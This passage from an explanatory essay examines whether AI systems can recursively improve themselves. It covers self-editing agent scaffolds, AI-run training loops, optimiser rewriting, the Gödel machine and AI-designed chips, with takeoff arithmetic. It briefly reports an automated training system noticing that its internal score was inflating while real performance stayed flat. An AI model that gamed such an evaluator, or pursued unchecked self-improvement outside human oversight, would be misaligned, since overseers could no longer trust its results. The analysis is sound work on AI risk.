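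Part of the gain seems to have come from the agent getting better at improving itself. When the researchers had the original agent do all the rewriting, progress tapered off quickly, whereas the full system kept improving. The system also did worse without the archive, because one bad change made all later changes harder. Running 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the researchers left open whether a longer run would bring further gains. They expected the frozen model to limit what any scaffold could achieve.

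In another test, which bears on how a scaffold and a model combine, the researchers took the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and replaced the model with others, without changing anything else.

| Model in the agent | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the original scaffold, but it scored almost ten points higher in the evolved scaffold. So a scaffold that has reached its limit with one model may perform better with the next, and a better model may be of little use until the scaffold improves. A system that alternates between improving the model and improving the scaffold could go further than the limit of either change alone suggests.

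#### Better at coding, or better at improving?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding skill to edit its own program, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself. One step in the loop was fixed, because human-written code determined how to turn test results into instructions for the next change.

In later work on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues made that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that does a task and the part that rewrites the program, so it can change how it makes changes. The language model stayed frozen. The new system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the older system's. The researchers then tried the new system on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on writing reward functions that teach a simulated robot to move. The table gives median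 scores from five runs, on tests that the systems had not trained on.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed rewriting part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

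Letting the system edit its own rewriting procedure clearly helped, but its lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The automatic changes matched good human engineering but did not clearly exceed it. The paper-review gain also looks larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning to use the right one.

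The most relevant experiment tested whether agents from these runs had become better at improving agents in general. The researchers froze the rewriting part of an evolved agent and gave it 50 rounds to build an agent for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then measured how much the best result improved on the starting point. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine and the original unevolved agent made almost no gain. Evolved hyperagents made large gains, nearly all of which came from their rewriting part rather than from skills at the earlier tasks. These hyperagents had developed general methods, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had worked.

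So self-improvement can make a system better at self-improvement while its weights, optimiser and chips stay fixed. The starting agent in the mathematics test failed on format, though, so a single repair could account for part of the jump. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, their results do not establish that the improvement is unbounded or self-accelerating.

#### Choosing what to improve

Several other successors change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants do, because a mediocre agent may have strong descendants. Live-SWE-Agent edits its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents, in stages, and keeps the tests stable during each stage.

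Some parts of a scaffold are hard for a model to write. On the SkillsBench benchmark, human-written instructions for particular jobs raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by language models gave no measurable gain. Other researchers have since built systems to close this gap.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude that current self-improvement consistently saturates. They suspect that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, the ability to simulate one's own workings and use the result to decide what to change. They borrow the idea from John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build more complex ones. They treat the threshold as a hypothesis and don't claim that mathematics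 alone shows today's models are below it. AlphaGo Zero suggests that a system can improve enormously at one task without introspection. Introspection might matter more for a system that has to redesign itself across many tasks, but nobody has tested that yet.

### When the loop runs through the weights

All these experiments hold something important fixed. Self-training usually keeps the same training program, and scaffold editing keeps the same weights. The main reply to the argument about bounded updates is that an AI that does AI research can combine the two methods.

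A commenter in *Sparks of RSI?* set out a version of this. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the only current method that teaches language models a wide variety of deep skills. In this method, a model attempts tasks that a program can check, and gradient updates reinforce the attempts that pass. A new scaffold won't teach a model to play good chess or make it fluent in an unfamiliar area of mathematics, but this kind of training might. Applying it is part of routine AI research, which AIs could learn to do.

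To improve its successor through better training tasks, an AI would have to identify a skill the successor needs, write tasks that exercise it and build a checker that the successor can't fool. It would then run the training and test the result on fresh tasks. If the skill is building better training tasks, the successor should be better at the next round of the same work. Every round can use plain Adam as the optimiser.

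Here each training run may be bounded, and the premise about gradient updates may be entirely correct, without putting a ceiling on the whole process. Suppose a model of ability $A$ can write tasks that take its successor up to ability $C(A)$ and no further. Then

$$A_{n+1} = C(A_n)$$

$C(A)$ is the highest ability that a system can reach by training on tasks written by a model of ability $A$. If this ceiling is always 20% above the ability of the model that wrote the tasks, then $C(A) = 1.2A$, and ability multiplies by about 95 in 25 rounds. If $C(A) = 1 + 0.5A$, a system that starts at 1 goes to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never passes 2. In both cases, every training run levels off. The outcome depends on how much the ceiling rises when a better model sets the tasks. A network of fixed size can't keep improving forever, but a takeoff doesn't require unlimited improvement.

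Whether the ceiling moves enough is disputed, partly because it is unclear whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mostly brings out ones that a model already learned from human text. If it only brings them out, each model has a limited reserve, which the loop will exhaust. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning does more than that, citing gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad with fairly small models, and solutions to some open technical problems. However, the commenter did not think a takeoff by this route was likely in the near future, and put most of the probability of human-level AI on unknown breakthroughs and the effects of greater scale.

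There is some evidence that AIs can run this kind of loop. The survey describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that handled the later stages of training a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks and four rounds, without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, analysed the results and chose what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while the external score stayed flat, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning. This kind of evaluator failure stops simpler loops. But people had chosen the goal and the range of options, and for the loop to close, the newly trained model would have to take over the research and do it better than its predecessor.

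#### Why a better model may not be a better model-builder

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: that models can keep improving themselves, that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process keeps its efficiency. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he thinks friction weakens all three assumptions and expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

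One source of friction is that agents can lower a test loss or raise a single reward, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert says the best researchers are the ones who can make many ideas work together. Getting better at some tasks does not automatically make a model better at designing experiments. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, and says it never changed his job.

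Another limit is that people run out of useful work to give agents. A researcher may benefit a lot from three or four agents and somewhat from thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to face the same problem, particularly if the agents are copies of similar models and tend to have the same ideas. A reader replied that mathematics offers a nearly endless supply of useful training data. That would solve the shortage of tasks, but a model would still have to apply what it learns from mathematics to AI research.

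The survey gives a more specific example of the gap, which it calls "scientific amnesia". Some companies' training pipelines keep the behaviour that a model learned in earlier rounds but don't record lessons about how to run the next round better, so the improvement process itself doesn't improve. A system could fix this failure by recording and reusing such lessons, without a new optimiser.

Lambert's objections are about how much each gain helps produce the next. They don't imply that weight updates can improve an AI less than other changes can. Most of them would apply equally to an AI that designed optimisers or chips, because agents that can't coordinate, or can't tell a better design from a worse one, will have trouble improving any part of the system.

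#### Does self-editing matter?

Some sceptics say that the original picture of a seed AI hardly applies to deep learning. Yudkowsky imagined a program that reads its own source code and finds flaws in it. A neural network's abilities are spread across billions of weights, with no tidy modules to inspect. Working out useful changes to those weights by reasoning alone would be very difficult, and gradient descent already calculates them. On this view, AIs will improve mainly by training successors, which takes a lot of money and computing time, so a takeoff in days or weeks is unlikely.

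This is a good reason to expect each round of improvement to take a long time, but not to expect a low limit on how far improvement can go. It also weakens the claim that a seed AI must modify its own deepest parts, because an AI can help to train a better successor without understanding any of its own weights. The readable source code of a deep-learning system defines the architecture, prepares the data, runs the training and evaluates the results. An AI can edit all of it as ordinary text, including the few lines that contain the optimiser's update rule.

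## Rewriting the optimiser

Every step of a training run applies the optimiser's update rule, so a better rule helps every model trained with it. This is probably why rewriting the optimiser seems like a deeper change than training. But the fourth premise of the argument about seed AIs is a stronger claim, that the gains from such rewrites have no ceiling.

### What happens in one update

The usual optimiser for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam. For each weight $w$, it computes

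$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and $m$ and $v$ are Adam's running averages of the weight's recent gradients and of their squares. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ shrinks every weight a little at each step, which is known as weight decay, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 10. Plain gradient descent would move the second weight 10,000 times as far as the first. In AdamW the fraction is about 1 for both, so apart from weight decay they move equally far.

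AdamW treats each weight separately, although most weights in a language model belong to large matrices that work as units. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, updates each matrix as a whole. It takes a matrix $M$ of averaged gradients, which can be split into directions and strengths as $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, with the strengths in $\Sigma$. Muon discards the strengths and moves the weights by roughly $UV^{\top}$. If the gradient has strengths of 100, 1 and 0.01 in three directions, Muon moves the weights about equally far in all three, so the model also learns from directions that are rarely emphasised in the data. Calculating $UV^{\top}$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains that AdamW still handles the remaining weights, including those in the output layer and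 in the embeddings, which turn fragments of text into numbers.

### What a better rule buys

A better optimiser reaches the same loss with less data or computing. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, express this in a formula for the loss of a trained model:

$$L = \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training text. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a fit to AdamW, for which both multipliers, $\rho_N$ and $\rho_D$, equal 1. If another optimiser has a $\rho_D$ of 2, the model learns as if it had twice as much text. With the fitted $\beta$ of about 0.38, that cuts the middle term by 23%.

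However large $\rho_D$ becomes, the loss can't fall below $E$ plus the term for model size. More generally, a model of fixed size has some best setting of its weights, and even a perfect optimiser could only find that setting. With all else held fixed, rewriting the optimiser is therefore bounded in efficacy by the same ceiling that limits gradient updates. The saving in compute is also limited, because training a model to any useful level takes some computing. Premise 4 fails if we apply to optimisers the test that premise 3 applies to gradient updates.

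Someone can go past that floor by using the saving to train a larger model on more data, but then the optimiser is no longer the only thing that has changed. It then matters whether a better optimiser gives the same multiplier at every scale or an advantage that grows with scale, as a better sorting method's advantage grows with the length of the list. The advantage would grow if the new optimiser changed an exponent in the formula.

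Experiments on simplified models have given conflicting results on this. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained models on fixed random features, a standard simplification in scaling theory. The loss fell with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.12}$ under gradient descent and as $N^{-0.31}$ under the full natural gradient, a more elaborate method. At those rates, halving the loss requires a model about 320 times as large with gradient descent, but only about nine times as large with the full natural gradient. Ramani and Jain leave open whether large language models behave similarly.

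Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, studied a single layer like the last one in a language model and found that changing the optimiser made no lasting difference to the scaling exponent. They split the layer's loss into a part that falls as the weights grow and the model's predictions get sharper, and a part that falls as the weights come to point in the right direction. Under gradient descent, both parts fell roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of steps. Adam reduced the first part faster and the second much more slowly. Once they had tuned the step size for each amount of data $D$, the best achievable loss fell as $D^{-1/3}$ for both optimisers, so eight times as much data halved the loss. Results for five other optimisers, including Muon, were consistent with this rule.

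Measurements on real language models can't yet settle whether a new optimiser changes the scaling exponents or only gives a constant multiplier. Volkova and colleagues found that fitting separate exponents for each optimiser is unstable, because very different sets of constants fit the same runs almost equally well. When they used shared exponents instead, they predicted the loss of a larger model with less than half the error. A constant multiplier is therefore the better working assumption, though only over the range they tested, up to 1.5 billion weights.

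### Learned and AI-designed optimisers

Researchers have tried for a decade to have machines produce the update rule. In a learned optimiser, a small neural network takes in a weight's recent gradients and outputs its next step. Researchers train this network by having it train many small models and adjusting it based on how well those models perform, a process called meta-training. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the approach in 2016.

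The most ambitious attempt, VeLO, came in 2022. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that meta-training it took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the compute used for GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks but failed on models with more than 600 million weights.

Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, about 650,000 times less chip time than VeLO's, ignoring the difference between the chips. It learned from four image-classification tasks, with pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger. It stayed stable and outperformed well-tuned AdamW. Most of the progress came from people redesigning the method. Moudgil and colleagues fixed the size of the network's output, left the choice of step size to the user and added Muon's matrix step.

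*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) refines the approach further by using an expert optimiser to guide the learned one during meta-training. Muon worked best as the expert for Celo2. The resulting optimiser beat AdamW on every task and was competitive with Muon on language models. Ten years of work have brought learned optimisers roughly level with the best hand-designed optimiser, partly by incorporating it.

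Another approach is to search for a formula. In 2023, Chen and colleagues used program search to find Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradients only to choose the direction. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average instead of two. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a careful comparison by Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), found that Lion performed about as well as AdamW, at worst about 5% slower, and fell further behind as models grew.

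By 2026, AI agents were running such searches themselves. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the roles of theorist, designer, engineer and reviewer. The theorist suggests a mechanism, and the designer writes it as several short programs in a special language for optimisers. The engineer tests the valid programs by training small language models with them, then tries the better programs on larger models. The reviewer scores the results and records what failed. The agents found an optimiser called RS-MR, which outperformed Muon in the researchers' own training tests while using about as much memory. Like Muon, RS-MR updates only the weight matrices, and AdamW updates the other parameters.

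OPTScientist can also enlarge its search space. If candidates keep failing because the language can't express a promising idea, the system may add a new operation, such as a smooth way to mix two update rules. This is an advance on EURISKO, which never found a way past the kinds of improvement its heuristics could reach. But the agents can't rewrite the compiler or the tests, so by the definition in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* this is still bounded self-refinement against a fixed evaluator, even though the system is rewriting an optimiser.

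### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

Papers often report that a new optimiser needs half as much compute as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of these comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. They showed that changing only the step size in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights.

They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing helped, and repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data. No rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best matrix-based optimisers, such as Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with a standard amount of data.

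Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the decline to poorly chosen settings. A full search for the best settings on a large model takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small model and use a rule to scale its settings for the large one. With rules derived for each optimiser, Muon and two similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When the team left the settings unscaled, the advantage quickly disappeared. Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. The team estimates that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the compute needed.

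Muon has mostly kept its advantage in larger experiments, contrary to the prediction that it would vanish. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has used Muon to train a model with a trillion weights. *Dion3* (2026) attributes part of Moonshot's success to favourable conditions, including that the model's matrices were mostly small and that the software happened to store them conveniently.

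Optimisers also need adjusting as models grow. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured the strengths (singular values) of Muon's gradient matrices in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. In some late layers, the weakest strengths shrink so quickly with model size that Muon's usual approximation will fail in frontier-scale models unless developers retune it or run it for more rounds.

An optimiser that needs less data doesn't necessarily save time, because the more elaborate rules take longer to compute and require more communication between chips. Volkova and colleagues measured the data savings on two families of models and the running time on one of them. The table gives the multipliers relative to AdamW for Muon, SOAP and two other matrix-based optimisers.

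| Optimiser | Data, OLMo models | Data, Llama models | Running time, OLMo models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 | 1.44 |

In the fit for running time, Muon's remaining advantage is a model-size multiplier of 1.22. Running times also depend heavily on the software and chips. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports the same problem in much larger models that generate images. Muon kept its advantage per step from 1.3 billion to 15 billion weights and ended at a lower loss, but AdamW reached the intermediate levels of loss in less time.

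The speed-up need not shrink with scale if people adjust the settings well, but there is little sign that it grows. A speed-up of between 1.1 and 2 times saves a great deal of money for a company that spends billions on training, but it is a one-time saving, much like that from a better chip.

### A faster part of a slower whole

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved a different part of the training code. It uses language models to propose and rewrite programs, and an automatic test to select the best. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports a 23% speedup in a kernel (low-level chip code) used to train Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that this shortened Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

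The difference arises because the kernel was only a small part of the work. If a part takes a share $s$ of the total time and becomes $f$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/f}$$

| Share of the time | Part is 1.23 times as fast | Part is twice as fast | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1.82 | 10 |

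The two figures for Gemini imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5%. The loop is recursive, since Gemini models help AlphaEvolve find code that trains later Gemini models, but a 1% saving on a three-month training run brings the next model forward by less than a day.

The same formula applies to an optimiser, which speeds up training but not the other work of building a better AI. Suppose training runs take half of a research project's time and people spend the other half planning, writing code and studying results. An optimiser that makes training 1.4 times as fast would then make the project 1.17 times as fast, and no optimiser could make it more than twice as fast.

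This ceiling applies to improving one part alone. In the earlier example of a job with thirty equal parts, doubling the speed of every part once made the whole job twice as fast. The first doubling speeds up the whole job by only 1.7% and the last by 3.3%, because the other parts take less time by then. A second round of doublings would make the job four times as fast as it was originally. An AI that can improve every part repeatedly isn't limited by the ceiling on any one of them, but it has to keep finding improvements.

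### Can the rewrites continue?

Switching optimisers from AdamW to Muon can yield a gain only once. Yampolskiy suggests classifying self-improving software by the number of improvements it can make, with a single fundamental improvement as the most trivial case. An AI that rewrites its optimiser once belongs to that case, unless the rewrite leads to further improvements.

Some recent optimisers build on earlier ones. MuonH is a version of Muon that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. *Puro-2B* (2026) estimates, from a fit to five models with up to 1.7 billion weights, that MuonH has a 1.19-fold compute advantage over ordinary Muon. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) introduce MuonMD, which fixes the size in the same way but adds adjustable scale factors for each row and column. MuonMD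 reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute on models with up to 6.7 billion weights, and it also beat ordinary Muon.

Other refinements add very little. One method changes how Muon's weight decay works, and it seemed to cut compute by a factor of 1.52 when the original and modified versions used the same settings. When *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tuned each version separately on very small models, the factor fell to 1.03. The remaining advantage was real and grew somewhat with model size, but detecting it took careful tuning and repeated runs. As gains get smaller, researchers need more experiments to tell them from noise.

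AdamW has been the standard optimiser for about a decade, and the best alternatives now need roughly half as much compute, which works out to a gain of about 7% a year. The historical rate should not be treated as a limit, because people achieved most of that gain and AIs might be much faster. But one would expect faster progress than this if access to the optimiser by itself led to explosive growth.

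A series of rewrites accelerates only if each one makes the next easier to find. A faster optimiser helps in one respect by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips, including tests of new optimisers. Suppose each rewrite makes training 1.4 times as fast, and each takes $d$ times as many experiments to find as the one before. If only the experiments take time, each search lasts $d/1.4$ times as long as the previous one.

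With $d = 2$, a search that took one year at first takes about 25 years by the tenth rewrite. With $d = 1.2$, the searches get shorter, and infinitely many would fit into seven years. Ord's conditions for singular growth would then hold in the model but not in reality, because experiments can't become arbitrarily short. People also need time to think, unless AIs take over that work too.

OPTScientist had a related problem, because the candidate that did best in short tests was not the best in long training runs. The researchers therefore chose the final optimiser by its long-run results. An AI can write a new update rule in seconds, but finding out whether it works well for a large model may take weeks. Small tests with reliable scaling rules could shorten the wait considerably, and would also help improve other parts of an AI system. Ord mentions work by Andrej Karpathy in 2026 in which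 AI ran experiments to improve AI systems step by step. Agents of that kind can change the data, the architecture or the settings as easily as the update rule.

### An optimiser that trains a better optimiser designer

The view that rewriting the optimiser is special is most plausible for an AI that designs optimisers and trains its successor with the best one it finds. If the successor is a better designer, it finds a still better optimiser, and so on. The optimiser, supposedly the crucial part, changes in every round, and each change helps to produce the next.

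If the AI uses a faster optimiser to train its successor to the same loss as before, the successor arrives sooner but has about the same ability. To get a more able successor, the AI has to use the saved compute for more training or a larger model. With a data multiplier of 1.4 and the fitted exponent of 0.38, the successor's data-related loss falls by about 12%. Nobody has measured how much that would improve its designs, and the lower loss might help more with writing essays than with inventing update rules.

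Suppose that the first optimiser is 1.4 times as efficient as the old one, and that each successor's improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, is half the size of the one before. The next optimiser is then about 1.18 times as efficient as the first, and the next about 1.09 times as efficient as that. The product of all the improvements, however many rounds there are, is

$$1.4^{\,1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots} = 1.4^2 = 1.96$$

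A system can rewrite its optimiser forever without ever doubling its efficiency if the gains shrink quickly enough. If every successor instead finds another 1.4-fold improvement, efficiency rises about 29-fold in ten rounds. The system changes the same part in both cases, and the only difference is how much a better designer improves the next design.

A learned optimiser can form an even tighter loop, because it is itself a neural network that an optimiser can train. *Celo* (2025) tested Celo2's predecessor on 17 tasks, which included training other learned optimisers. If a learned optimiser trains a copy of its own network on the same small tasks, with the same measure of success, it may find the best settings for that network sooner. Further rounds then bring nothing new, as with a compiler that compiles itself. To go further, something has to change the tasks, the measure of success or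 the design of the network, as people did between VeLO and Celo2.

### The Gödel machine

If access to deeper parts were enough for unbounded improvement, a system that could rewrite all of its code should do best. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It can change its problem-solving code, its learning rules and even the procedure it uses to look for changes.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and what it should achieve. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs. When it finds a proof that a particular rewrite will serve the goal better than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite. The proof must account for the possibility that further searching would find something even better. If the axioms are true, every rewrite is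 therefore the best available choice by the machine's own standard, and the machine can't adopt a change that does well on a test without serving the goal better.

However, the machine may never find such a proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a certain rewrite would help may be one of them. Even if a proof exists, it may take too long to find. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 symbols, and a proof about a whole program would be much longer than 100 symbols. A better search procedure could avoid most of the useless strings, but the machine can adopt one only after its original procedure has found a proof that the switch would help.

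Yampolskiy groups Gödel machines with brute-force methods that are optimal in theory but computationally infeasible, and says that such a method is certain to find a better program if one exists. A Gödel machine is certain to find, at most, the improvements it can prove from its axioms, and that excludes much of what AI researchers need to know. For example, whether Muon trains a given language model faster than AdamW depends on the text, the architecture and the chips, and researchers found out by trying it.

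A Gödel machine can rewrite every line of its code, but if it never finds a proof that a rewrite would help, it runs the original code forever and gains nothing. AlphaGo Zero, which could change only its weights, went from random moves to superhuman play in three days.

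## Designing faster accelerators

In the argument about seed AIs, better accelerators are the other example of a change with unlimited gains. A faster accelerator helps more widely than a better optimiser, since training runs, experiments and AI agents all need chips. But a factory has to make a new chip before it can run anything, while an AI can write and start testing a new update rule in seconds.

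### From a plan to a data centre

A chip goes through six main stages, and AI now contributes to nearly all of them.

| Stage | What happens | What AI does in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Designers decide what the chip should be good at and divide the work among its units | Agents propose changes, but people usually set the plan |
| Circuit design | Engineers write code that specifies what the circuits do at each tick of the clock | Models write and improve this code |
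| Verification | Engineers simulate the design and prove parts of it correct | Agents write tests, find bugs and fix them |
| Layout | Software turns the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and connects them | Trained systems choose positions for large blocks |
| Manufacture | A factory builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer | Very little that speeds up the factory's machines |
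| Installation | Engineers test the chips, program them and connect them to power and networks | Models write low-level chip code |

Engineers call sending the finished layout to the factory "tapeout". Before tapeout, the chip exists only as files, which an AI can edit and test like any other program. Afterwards, fixing a mistake in the circuits usually means making the chip again.

Engineers have used AI for chip layout for years. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to arrange the large blocks of a circuit, which people have already designed. It does not invent the architecture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip for the previous three generations of its TPUs. AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence. Sequoia, one of the company's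 investors, says their core belief is that chip design is the bottleneck on computing power.

Language-model agents have recently taken on whole chip-design projects. An early version of Design Conductor built a simple processor in about 12 hours, though some observers pointed out that its models may have seen similar open designs in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes an improved version that spent about 80 hours building an accelerator to compress the data that a language model stores while it writes. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directing AI agents on evenings and weekends went from an application to the tapeout of a small chip in five weeks.

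### How far redesign can go

In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, had agents improve BOOM, an open-source processor core that researchers had developed over more than a decade. In each round, the agents studied where the core lost time and changed particular parts of the design. A test program that they could not alter then measured the result. In less than a month, without human intervention, the agents produced a core that ran a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast through redesign alone. Cui and colleagues had first spent many months developing the system of agents.

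The new core completes 85% more instructions per clock cycle, and its clock runs 27% faster. It takes up 33% more area, so speed per unit of area rose by a factor of about 1.76. The agents first worked only on instructions per cycle. When those gains levelled off, the researchers changed the goal to total running time, which a faster clock also reduces. BOOM probably had more room for improvement than a leading commercial chip, since earlier versions were comparable to the cores in cheap phones.

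Chip design has a ceiling for much the same reason as training. A given manufacturing process can fit only so many transistors on a chip, and each needs some energy to switch, so for any task, some arrangement of them must be best. With everything else held fixed, designing accelerators is therefore bounded in efficacy, and premise 4 fails for chips as it did for optimisers. A better manufacturing process raises the ceiling, but that is a different kind of change and may require new machines.

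### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is probably the strongest example so far of AI helping to design a large accelerator that has been built. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June with its partner Broadcom, and said it went from initial design to tapeout in nine months. A new chip of this type normally takes a year and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. The article adds that Broadcom saves time by reusing its own circuits in different customers' chips, so the short schedule isn't due to AI alone.

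The nine months also leave out the earliest work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) starts the count at the first circuit code and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tapeout in November 2025.

OpenAI's models helped engineers explore and check ways of implementing the plan and improve the arithmetic circuits. The circuits improved on human designs by 56% for multiplying 16-bit numbers, 21% for multiplying and adding 4-bit numbers, and 10% for keeping 32-bit running totals. AI also reduced the area of the matrix-multiplication units by 10%, and of the units that apply one operation to many numbers at once by 8%. If the matrix units filled half the chip, the 10% reduction would free 5% of its area. Tom's Hardware points out that people remained responsible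 for the architecture.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as comparable Nvidia systems. Jalapeño has newer memory than those systems, so Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's Rubin, which uses the same type of memory, is a fairer comparison. Jalapeño did more work per watt than Rubin but about the same amount per dollar. The comparison with Rubin may understate Jalapeño's efficiency, because only Rubin's figures included a software technique that makes text generation much cheaper.

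Nine months after tapeout, OpenAI still had only engineering samples. It planned to start installing Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues report that most of the production is due at the end of 2027. The process from the first hiring to large-scale production will therefore take about three and a half years. If AI had done the nine months of design instantly, the process would have been only about 1.27 times as fast.

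Jalapeño is for inference, which means running trained models, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design it for training. It could still speed up AI research, because research agents run by inference and, in reinforcement learning, a model has to generate the answers it learns from.

The models also helped to program the finished chip. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written low-level code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. OpenAI can use such code on every installed Jalapeño as soon as it passes its tests, without manufacturing new chips.

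### Redwood, a design without a factory

Architect Labs, a start-up that came out of stealth in June 2026, has given AI a larger share of the design. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* describes its plan to build an AI system that designs and verifies custom chips from start to finish. In *Redwood* (2026), the company reports that two people wrote only a high-level specification for an accelerator, and AI produced everything else in under two weeks, including the circuit code, tests, formal proofs and low-level software.

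The company's paper and announcement also appear in Chinese in Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*. The tests covered more than 95% of the code and functions in every block. After most changes to the specification, the system could redesign the accelerator, check it and have it running again within 48 hours.

That was possible because Redwood ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. As of September 2026, Architect Labs had not sent the design to a factory. The company projects that a version made by Samsung would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and 3.4 times the performance per watt. The Jetson is a small computer for devices such as robots and drones, not a data-centre accelerator. R&D World reports that Nvidia has announced a successor for the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current version.

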